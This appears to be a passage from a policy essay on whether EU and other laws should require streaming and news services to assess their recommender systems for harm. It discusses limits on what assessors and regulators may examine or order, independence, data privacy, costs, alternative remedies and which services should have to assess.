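Reports have done best when they contain facts that a company can count or copy. A state should also be careful about turning results into a scripted warning. In its suit against Minnesota's warning-label law, NetChoice (2026) notes that a federal court blocked a similar requirement in Colorado in 2025, a decision now under appeal.

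### What the assessor may examine

The most important safeguard is to limit assessments to design features and outcomes across a group, as in the autoplay example, and never to assess named titles or viewpoints.

American courts have accepted that some design features are separate from speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes a ruling on an Arkansas ban on addictive design. The judge thought the state could probably ban infinite scroll, because people could still reach the same posts by clicking to load more. A pause between episodes likewise leaves every episode available. But the judge found that other features, such as buttons for liking and commenting, were expressive, and that the law as a whole was probably unconstitutional. The assessor therefore can't rely on the label "design feature" and has to ask whether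 changing the feature would alter what anyone can say or see.

This safeguard makes some harms harder to find. If a recommender steered a distressing drama towards the viewers it affects most, a randomised comparison of two rankings could reveal the extra distress but not its source. The company would then have to work out which programmes caused it, and could keep that analysis private.

False beliefs are harder to assess because somebody has to decide what is true. That is fairly safe for a claim that a herbal tea cures cancer, but dangerous for a claim about a disputed policy. Lawmakers should therefore list the outcomes that companies must measure, so that an assessor can't later add something as vague as "social cohesion".

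A review could also exempt the places on a page that people fill. In the example of the news home page with 20 places, the assessor would examine only the 17 that software fills and ignore the three that editors control. This protects the editors' choice of lead story, but a company could abuse the exemption by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. Someone who approves 1,000 pages in an eight-hour day spends less than half a minute on each. The exemption should therefore apply only if a person chose the specific item, knowing what it was, and all readers of that edition see it.

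American law makes this exemption awkward to draft. The Congressional Research Service reports that a judge applied strict scrutiny to a Virginia law limiting minors' time on social media because the law exempted services consisting mainly of news, sports or entertainment. Exempting news sites to protect journalism could therefore endanger the whole law. Exempting places according to how they were filled, whatever their subject, is safer but still carries some risk, since the Virginia judge also objected to an exemption for material "preselected by the provider", which favoured companies' own selections over users' posts.

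### What the regulator may order

The law should also bar the regulator from ordering a service to remove, demote or promote an item. Canada has a narrower rule of this kind. Its Online Streaming Act, passed in 2023, lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on how services such as Netflix and Spotify present Canadian programmes, but the CRTC's orders may not require "a specific computer algorithm or source code".

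The Canadian clause protects how a company builds its algorithm more than what the company chooses to recommend. While the bill was before the Senate in 2022, the CRTC's chairman, Ian Scott, explained that the regulator could specify an outcome and leave the platform to manipulate its own algorithm to produce it. A regulator that can require a tenth of recommended songs to be Canadian doesn't need to write the code. That may be acceptable for a cultural quota that parliament has openly debated, but in a harm review the same power could be used to demand fewer stories about crime. The prohibition should therefore cover targets defined by subject or viewpoint, as well as individual items and algorithms.

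A stronger safeguard is for the regulator to require a sound experiment and a published result, and to let the company decide whether to change anything. This prevents officials from designing the home page, but the company may do nothing. Publication would put some pressure on it from subscribers, journalists and investors, though they may not care much about lost sleep.

One compromise is to let the regulator require a remedy only for features that work the same way whatever is playing. The company would choose the remedy, which for autoplay could be a pause, a reminder or a different default, and then measure the harm again. For the order of news articles, the company would only have to publish the results.

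Public broadcasters show that a service can check its own recommender without a regulator supervising the results. The BBC published principles for its use of machine learning in 2021, with a checklist that its teams use to review their own systems. Its editorial staff have also examined recommendations for the audio app BBC Sounds before listeners received them. Engineers at ZDF, a German public broadcaster, have described publicly how they measure the diversity of its recommendations, the share of the catalogue recommended and the bias towards popular programmes.

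These checks fit easily with editorial freedom because editors help decide what counts as a good result. They are less useful as a model for finding harm because they mostly examine what the software recommends, not how people sleep or feel afterwards. The BBC and ZDF also have a public mission to measure themselves against, which Netflix lacks, and both are checking their own work.

### Who carries out the review

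An assessor should be independent of ministers, who have an interest in how news services rank stories about them. In South Korea, a committee of outside experts has reviewed the news algorithm of Naver, the portal where many Koreans read the news. In 2017 Naver admitted that an employee had made articles critical of a football body less prominent at that body's request. The company then moved towards automated selection and in 2018 appointed the committee, which concluded that staff could not interfere with individual results.

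The original wrong was therefore a person's decision, made in a place that a person controlled. A harm review that exempted such places would not have covered it. A rule against undisclosed favours would suit that kind of case better, since nobody would have to decide how prominent the articles should have been.

In January 2022, a second committee found no sign that the algorithm sorted publishers by political leaning, but it did find that large outlets got more exposure. In July 2023, politicians from the ruling party alleged that Naver had changed its ranking to the disadvantage of conservative publishers, and the Korea Communications Commission opened an inquiry. South Korea's president appoints some of that regulator's members, including its head. Whether or not the complaint had merit, Naver now had a reason to consider how the ruling party would view its next ranking.

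Naver's committees were better placed than the government to review political news, but Naver had appointed them. Independence from ministers is little use if the company can choose a lenient assessor, as the auditors' uneven work under the DSA suggests. A public body with its own budget, whose members serve fixed terms, could appoint assessors from a list. The companies would pay a levy but have no say in who reviews them. Politicians might still influence appointments to that body, so the limits on what it may examine matter even if its members are honest.

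### Records, sources and appeals

Assessors need data about what people watched or read, which can reveal their politics, religion or health. Removing names gives little protection. Netflix published film ratings from about 480,000 anonymous subscribers for a competition. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to identify 99% of the records uniquely, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Someone who knew that much about a colleague in the data could find the colleague's other ratings.

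An assessor should therefore run the analysis on the service's own computers and take away only results for large groups. Even those results need care, since someone could calculate one member's figure from the exact averages for 1,000 people and for the same group without that member. Outsiders can't easily check work done this way, but a court or a second assessor could repeat the analysis under the same conditions.

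A news organisation also needs to keep its sources and unpublished work out of the review. The European Media Freedom Act already restricts attempts to make journalists reveal their sources. A ranking study rarely needs drafts or editors' messages, so the law can exclude them. That could hide an instruction to bury a story, but a regulator allowed to search a newsroom's messages for such an instruction can also discover who has been leaking to the newsroom.

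Finally, a service should be able to appeal to a court against an order or an informal letter that hints at one. A right of appeal limits a regulator who goes too far, but appeals are slow. California passed its children's design law in 2022, and four years later the courts were still dealing with preliminary orders. A small news site may give in long before a court rules. Suspending any order about ranking until the ruling would help, provided that measurement continues. Otherwise, a company could use appeals to avoid ever producing results.

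### Two test cases

In the first invented case, a video service tests late-night autoplay on 40,000 users aged 13 to 17, with their parents' consent. From 10 p.m., half keep autoplay and the other half get a pause after each episode. Those with the pause sleep four minutes longer on average. If sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 5.2 minutes.

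In the second, a government-appointed assessor examines a news site that published 30 articles about scandals in party P and 10 about scandals in party Q. The articles about P received 80% of the 40 articles' views. The assessor concludes that the site ranks P's scandals too high.

| Safeguard | Autoplay and teenagers' sleep | One party's scandals |
|---|---|---|
| Examine only features and group outcomes | Met: a feature and minutes of sleep | Broken: the assessor sorts articles by party |
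| Exempt places that people fill | Met: editors still choose which series to promote | Met only if the study leaves out hand-picked stories |
| Bar orders about items | Met: every episode stays available | Broken by any order to correct the finding |
| Leave the remedy to the service | Met: it can choose a pause, a reminder or a new default | Of little use: any correction changes the political balance |
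| Use an independent assessor | Easy to arrange | Broken: P or Q may be in government |
| Protect records | Sleep data need strict protection | Reading records reveal political interests |
| Allow an appeal | A court can check the experiment | A court would have to judge the news |

The autoplay finding passes the test because the report would state a measured difference, and nobody would have to write that a programme is bad for children. Such a report would still be untested under American law, because the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on one limited to features that prolong use.

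Detailed results could bring content back into the review. Suppose teenagers lose ten minutes of sleep to autoplay when they watch thrillers and one minute when they watch documentaries. The company might reasonably use that result to pause autoplay only for thrillers. A regulator shouldn't require the breakdown, because it could easily lead to official concern about thrillers. The overall figure is enough to show that autoplay reduces sleep.

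The assessor should not be allowed to make the finding about scandals, even though part of it is measurable. If a newest-first order would have given the articles about P 75% of the views, the recommender added five percentage points. But the assessor's complaint depends on knowing the right share. That might be 50% if the parties deserve equal treatment, 75% if coverage should follow what the site's journalists published, or 90% if P's scandals were much more serious. An experiment can't show which figure is right, and a government that could choose one would control how prominently the press covers the government's own misconduct.

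Rival papers and academics can still examine the site's ranking and publish their own counts, and the editors might want to know that their software adds five points. If the site promised readers a neutral ranking while secretly taking money from Q, a consumer authority could act against the deception without deciding how much coverage P's scandals deserved.

### A duty to diversify the news

A law requiring news services to show people a wider range of news falls between these cases. It needn't favour any party, but its effect depends on how officials measure the range.

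A duty to vary topics is not neutral, because compliance can depend on how the regulator defines a topic. Suppose a reader divides her time equally between the election, parliament, a flood and football. One measure of variety is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4 topics. If the regulator merges the election and parliament into "politics", the shares become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the result falls to 1 / 0.375, or about 2.7. A service required to reach three would then be breaking the law, even though its articles had not changed.

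On an aggregator, counting publishers is easier, though it would make no sense on a newspaper's own site. A rule might limit each publisher to three of the top ten places. Officials could enforce it without reading the articles, and it resembles the American rule that made cable companies carry local channels. It would still push some good journalism down the page, for example when a local paper has most of the reporting on a flood.

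Germany's state media treaty of 2020 requires large services that select and rank other people's journalism to publish their main ranking criteria. They may not systematically depart from those criteria, for or against a particular publisher, without good reason. The regulator checks whether each service follows the criteria it chose, which limits hidden favouritism. The treaty also bans criteria that unfairly and systematically hinder publishers, and enforcing that ban requires more judgement from the regulator.

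A duty to balance viewpoints goes much further, because officials or their contractors would have to label articles as left-wing, right-wing or neither. It should be ruled out for the same reason as the finding about scandals. A harm review could reasonably require a news service to choose its own measure of variety, publish the results and explain any change of method. A limit on each publisher's share might be justified for a very large aggregator, but parliament should debate it openly as a rule about media ownership and access. An assessor who finds that people read a narrow range of news shouldn't be able to impose such a limit as a remedy.

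## Whether the benefits justify the cost, and the alternatives

Even a review that leaves publication decisions alone could cost more than it is worth. The fourth claim is that an assessment would find harm and reduce it enough to justify the cost. The first rounds under the EU's Digital Services Act gave little evidence of that. A better-designed duty might do more, but whether it would justify its cost depends on the size of the service and on whether a cheaper remedy would work as well.

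### Who wants what

Most public debate about streaming recommenders has concerned the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), and most of the positions date from before the Commission published its proposal in November 2026.

Broadcasters, streaming companies and publishers want lawmakers to concentrate on other companies. Cyprus Mail's *Media giants warn EU digital law could harm publishers* (2026) describes an April letter to the Commission from the broadcasters' association ACT, whose members include Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Sky. The European Publishers Council and the Motion Picture Association, to which Netflix belongs, also signed it. The signatories wrote that autoplay, recommenders and personalised advertising are not inherently harmful and are vital sources of revenue. They may be right about the harm, but they would lose money if a new rule shortened viewing.

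Beyond Mainstream, an alliance of specialist streaming services, signed the same letter. In August the alliance argued in Streaming Media that the biggest risks deserve the greatest scrutiny. That principle would spare its own members, but probably not Netflix or Disney, which have large audiences and extensive data about them.

Technology companies object mainly to overlapping rules. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) makes this case for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another industry group, opposed extending "DSA-style obligations to all online actors". In its commentary *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, the Brussels think tank EPC reports that Google, Apple and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms. The objection is reasonable for these three companies,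 which run services that must assess systemic risks under the DSA, but it doesn't apply to Netflix, which has no such duty.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, wants the most regulation. In its position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), EDRi lists streaming among the services that steer people through defaults and recommendations, and asks for "behavioural design impact assessments". The earlier *A Rights-Based Digital Fairness Act* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2025) explains that these would set out the system's purpose, its designers' assumptions about behaviour, the results of the company's own experiments, and the measures taken against harm.

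The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends free speech and privacy online, has different priorities. In *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), it asks the EU, at a minimum, to curb unfair profiling and surveillance advertising. EDRi thanks EFF for contributing to its papers but says that members may take their own positions.

The academics Cobbe and Singh want to regulate recommending as an activity, whatever technology a company uses, but their main rules would apply only to "open" recommenders, which draw on material that the company has not selected. They write that services with a licensed catalogue, and publishers that rank their own stories, could "carry on as before". In 2019 they put Spotify in the licensed group, but the podcasts uploaded to it no longer fit that description. Their funders included Microsoft, which runs Bing.

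Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Why we need an ambitious DFA*, want rules for every digital service but have little faith in assessments. They write that in three rounds of assessments under the DSA, platforms largely avoided examining the risks of recommenders and interfaces built around engagement. They would prefer to ban hostile design and make companies prove that the rest is fair. Their criticism is awkward for supporters of assessment because it comes from researchers who accept that the harm is serious and have no revenue at stake.

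### The same feature on different services

The simplest argument for including streaming is that the same rule should apply to a feature wherever people use it. The DFA proposal partly follows this principle, since its ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every trader.

Streaming companies reply that they differ from social media because they vet their catalogues, earn their income from subscriptions and don't accept uploads from strangers. Vetting and the lack of uploads greatly reduce the risk of hate speech, scams and false medical claims, but they don't help a viewer who stays up too late. Subscription income weakens the companies' motive to prolong viewing but doesn't remove it, since Netflix's heavier viewers are more likely to stay subscribed.

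ACT's *Additional Comments to the DFA Consultation* (2025) adds that autoplay on its members' services usually just continues a story, as viewers expect from television. Television channels also run one programme into the next, but viewers traditionally had to wait a week for the next episode, while streaming services often have the whole season available.

ACT also wrote that there was no evidence that autoplay or recommenders in its sector contribute to problematic use. In the Netflix autoplay experiment, published a year earlier, people watched 21 minutes less a day with autoplay off. Those 21 minutes of television may not be a problem, as ACT could argue, but finding out requires measuring sleep or regret, which an assessment would do.

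Finally, ACT argues that recommenders extend editorial control, so restricting them restricts editorial choices. This argument has some force against an order to change a ranking, but much less against a duty to measure the effect of a pause between episodes.

It therefore makes more sense to apply the same rules to companies that might cause the same harm than to apply every rule to every company. If autoplay might make people sleep less on both YouTube and Netflix, both should have to measure sleep. Only YouTube should have to report on illegal uploads, so Netflix's assessment would be much shorter than one under the DSA.

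### Acting before there is proof

Nobody has shown that a streaming recommender harms a population's sleep or mental health, so a duty to assess would be a precaution. EDRi argues for precaution because companies hold "the data, the predictions, and the design power". If lawmakers wait for outsiders to prove harm, companies have a reason not to publish their data.

In its comments on personalisation, ACT wants gaps in the law "clearly identified and thoroughly documented" before anyone proposes a new law. This would be reasonable if outsiders could document those gaps. They have done so for autoplay, but they can't for Netflix's home page because members can't ask for a different ranking.

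Precaution justifies some duties more easily than others. A duty to measure costs money but needn't change anything that ordinary viewers see outside the test. Making a company prove that its design is fair is more demanding, and it runs into a statistical problem, because no experiment can show an effect of exactly zero. Suppose autoplay has no effect on sleep, the standard deviation is one hour, and the experiment happens to find no difference at all. The 95% confidence interval would still be:

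±1.96 × 60 × √(2/*n*) minutes, where *n* is the number of people in each group

With 40,000 people in each group, the company could rule out a loss of more than about 0.8 minutes, but with 1,000 it could rule out only a loss of more than 5.3 minutes. A large service might therefore pass a test that a small one would fail, even if both were harmless. Lawmakers who reverse the burden of proof would have to say how large a possible loss they will tolerate, and small services would need another way to comply.

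### What an assessment would cost

Published cost figures are broad. *Commission evaluation shows the benefits and limitations of online consumer protection laws* estimates that unfair online practices do at least €7.9 billion of harm to EU consumers a year, and that complying with EU consumer law costs businesses at most €737 million. In its call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), the European Commission said the €7.9 billion excludes lost time and mental harm. Domínguez de Olazábal quotes a later Commission estimate, which includes the value of lost time, that the DFA's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year.

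These figures cover everything from fake discounts to subscription traps, so they don't show whether assessing recommenders would be worth the cost. The DSA should be a better guide, but CERRE (2025), a think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators, criticises the economic analysis in the Commission's original impact assessment of that law as too weak. The DSA caps the yearly supervision fee for the largest platforms at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. For Netflix, which had a net income of $8.7 billion in 2024, the cap would be about $4.4 million. It doesn't cover what a company spends on its own staff, experiments or auditors.

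For a rough calculation, suppose the autoplay assessment described earlier, including the retest and an audit, costs €10 million, and that one member in ten often watches late at night. The new default gives those viewers 1.5 more minutes of sleep a night, or about nine hours a year each. The table compares the invented service of 20 million members with one of 200,000, assuming the smaller one could run the same study.

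| | 20 million members | 200,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night viewers | 2 million | 20,000 |
| Extra sleep in the first year | 18.3 million hours | 183,000 hours |
| Cost per hour of sleep | €0.55 | €55 |
| Cost per hour if only one assessment in ten finds such an effect | €5.48 | €548 |

The assessment looks like good value for the large service even if most such studies find nothing, especially as the benefit continues after the first year. It doesn't look like good value for the small service, which also couldn't run the study because it has only 20,000 late-night viewers and the study needs 80,000. If a tenth of those 20,000 took part in a simpler test, the service could reliably detect only an effect of about seven and a half minutes or more.

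The same figures support the complaint that regulation favours big companies. If the small service charges €6 a month, €10 million is more than two-thirds of its yearly revenue but roughly 0.03% of Netflix's. SMEunited (2026), which represents small businesses, similarly objected that overlapping requirements under the DFA would bring legal uncertainty and compliance costs. PPC Land's *Niche streamers say EU rules are quietly strangling them* reports that small streaming companies already blame inconsistent audiovisual rules for multiplying their costs and making it harder to enter the market. These companies have an interest in saying so, but a fixed cost does take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

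EDRi rejects lighter duties for small companies because people's rights don't depend on the size of the company. It wants regulators to supply templates and model assessments instead. Templates would reduce the paperwork, but a service with 20,000 late-night viewers would still not have the 80,000 it needs for its assessment.

### What other remedies can reach

Even good value isn't enough if something simpler would achieve the same result. The table sets six alternatives against the harms discussed earlier.

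| Remedy | Harms it could reduce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch or new default | Lost time and sleep from autoplay and similar features | Most effects of ranking |
| Choice of rival recommenders | Narrow recommendations, and pressure to keep watching | People who never choose one |
| Researcher access to data | Any harm visible in existing records | Rankings the company never tried |
| Liability after injury | Severe harm to identifiable people | Small shifts across millions |
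| Rules against self-preference | Unequal chances for creators and publishers | Sleep, distress and false beliefs |
| Voluntary checks | Whatever the company chooses to examine | Findings that would cost it money |

Changing a default is the strongest alternative to assessment. If autoplay keeps people watching longer than they want, lawmakers could require services to turn it off by default, without an assessment that needs 80,000 wristbands. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the DFA for requiring only an off switch. She compares this with cookie banners, which left people to click through confusing choices and turned them against the privacy rules. She also warns that companies might cite the switch as a defence against claims of manipulation.

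Nobody has shown that people sleep better without autoplay, but lawmakers could reasonably require it to be off by default now and use assessments to check the effect.

Ranking is harder, because every home page has to show items in some order. EDRi would make an unpersonalised version the default on every service. Researchers estimated that ranking by popularity would reduce engagement on Netflix by 12%. That would be a large loss if personalisation turned out to be harmless, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

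A service could instead let other companies supply the ranking. The social network Bluesky already lets users choose among feeds built by outsiders. On Netflix, a rival recommender might favour films that finish before a chosen bedtime. It would need access to the catalogue and to each user's viewing history, which creates a privacy risk. People who don't change their autoplay setting are also unlikely to look for another recommender, so this option would probably help confident users most.

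Giving researchers access costs the company less than an assessment, and researchers have less reason than the company to play down what they find. The EU could extend the DSA's rules on researcher access to cover Netflix without requiring Netflix to write an assessment. EDRi asks for similar access for regulators, who would be able to see companies' experiments, design logs and optimisation goals. Neither kind of access would provide evidence from experiments that the company has never run.

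Liability works best when one person suffers a serious injury and a court can trace the cause. EDRi wants courts to presume causation where manipulative design produces foreseeable harm. That would help a family like the one that sued Netflix over "13 Reasons Why", but a case still needs a claimant, and people don't sue over harms as small as 72 seconds of lost sleep. Cobbe and Singh would instead protect a platform from liability for illegal uploads that it recommends, as long as it recommends responsibly. This would give YouTube a reason to recommend responsibly, but not Netflix, which doesn't host user uploads.

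Cobbe and Singh would also forbid companies from unduly recommending their own products. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its shopping service in search results, so regulators can enforce such a rule when a company ranks its own products alongside its competitors'. The rule would be much harder to apply to Netflix's home page, where the company owns or licenses every title and may promote a new series for editorial reasons.

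Companies could also assess harm voluntarily. They know their systems best and would face little delay, but they have no reason to publish a finding that would reduce viewing.

None of these remedies supplies the most important missing evidence for streaming, the results of an experiment on ranking. Only the company can run that experiment, and it has a commercial reason not to. A duty to assess harm could make the company run it, but extending the DSA's current duty to Netflix probably wouldn't. If Albert, Sax and Helberger are right, a company with a broad duty will write about other things. The benefits are likely to justify the cost only if the law names the outcome to be measured, requires the experiment and applies to services large enough to run it.

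### Which services should have to assess

Lawmakers would need a trigger that decides which services have the duty. The table applies five possible triggers to Netflix and three invented services: a horror-film service with 200,000 members, a national newspaper with 10 million monthly readers, and a news aggregator with 60 million monthly users. All the audiences are in the EU.

| Trigger | Netflix | Horror-film service | National newspaper | News aggregator |
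|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly users | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A billion hours of use a year | Yes | No: 24 million | No: 120 million | Yes: 1.4 billion |
| Children likely to use it | Yes | Perhaps, on a parent's account | Perhaps | Yes |
| Over half of use comes from recommendations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preliminary finding of harm | Perhaps, for autoplay | Only if findings from other services count | No | No |

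A threshold based on user numbers is the easiest to check and would match the DSA, but it counts someone who reads one headline a month the same as someone who watches Netflix every night. One based on hours of use corrects this and suits harms such as lost sleep. It works badly for false beliefs, because someone can read a dangerous answer about a medicine in ten seconds. The duty should therefore apply to any service that passes either threshold.

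The presence of children is a good reason to study them separately but a poor test for whether to require an assessment. That test would cover very small services and leave out adults, who also lose sleep. Children's presence is also hard to measure. ACT points out that its members sign contracts with adults and that a whole household may share an account, so a service often can't tell who is watching.

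The share of use that comes from recommendations seems the most relevant measure, but it would include the horror service and could miss a much larger one. Companies could also lower the share by relabelling rows of recommendations as browsing. And as the estimates for Netflix suggest, a high share doesn't show that the ranking has a large effect.

Using a preliminary finding of harm as the trigger for a full assessment directs effort to where there is already evidence. As the only trigger, it repeats the problem of waiting for proof. Netflix, for example, might have to study autoplay, which outsiders have tested, but never its home page, which they can't test. EDRi's trigger is too broad. It would require a full assessment wherever profiling or optimisation is likely to distort people's autonomy, and a regulator could say that of almost any personalised page, including the horror service's.

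The best arrangement is probably to require large services to test their features for harm, and smaller services to act only on what those tests find. Netflix would have to test both autoplay and its home page. A small horror streaming service would have no duty until a study at a large service found that a feature they both used did harm. It would then have to adopt the remedy that had worked there or produce evidence that the feature affected its own members differently.

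Small services could work together to gather that evidence. MLex's *Specialized streamers urge EU to clarify exemptions in media rules* (2026) describes Beyond Mainstream as a group of 15 specialized streamers. Fifteen services the size of the one in the invented example would have 300,000 late-night viewers. Splitting about 28,000 of them into two groups would be enough to detect a two-minute effect of autoplay, but not to test 15 different home pages.

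The small streamers' experience also shows how an exemption can fail. Beyond Mainstream told the Commission that governments apply the exceptions for small services in EU audiovisual law too rigidly. According to PPC Land, a service with the same catalogue in two countries may be exempt in one and not in the other. The EU should therefore set the threshold for assessments itself and count each service's audience once, across all member states.

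The newspaper would fall below the threshold. This is reasonable because its readers spend little time on the site and its editors choose much of what they see. The aggregator would be covered, but a study of sleep would be of little use. It should instead measure how its ranking divides readers among publishers and what those readers know about major events, then publish the results without being ordered to change those outcomes.
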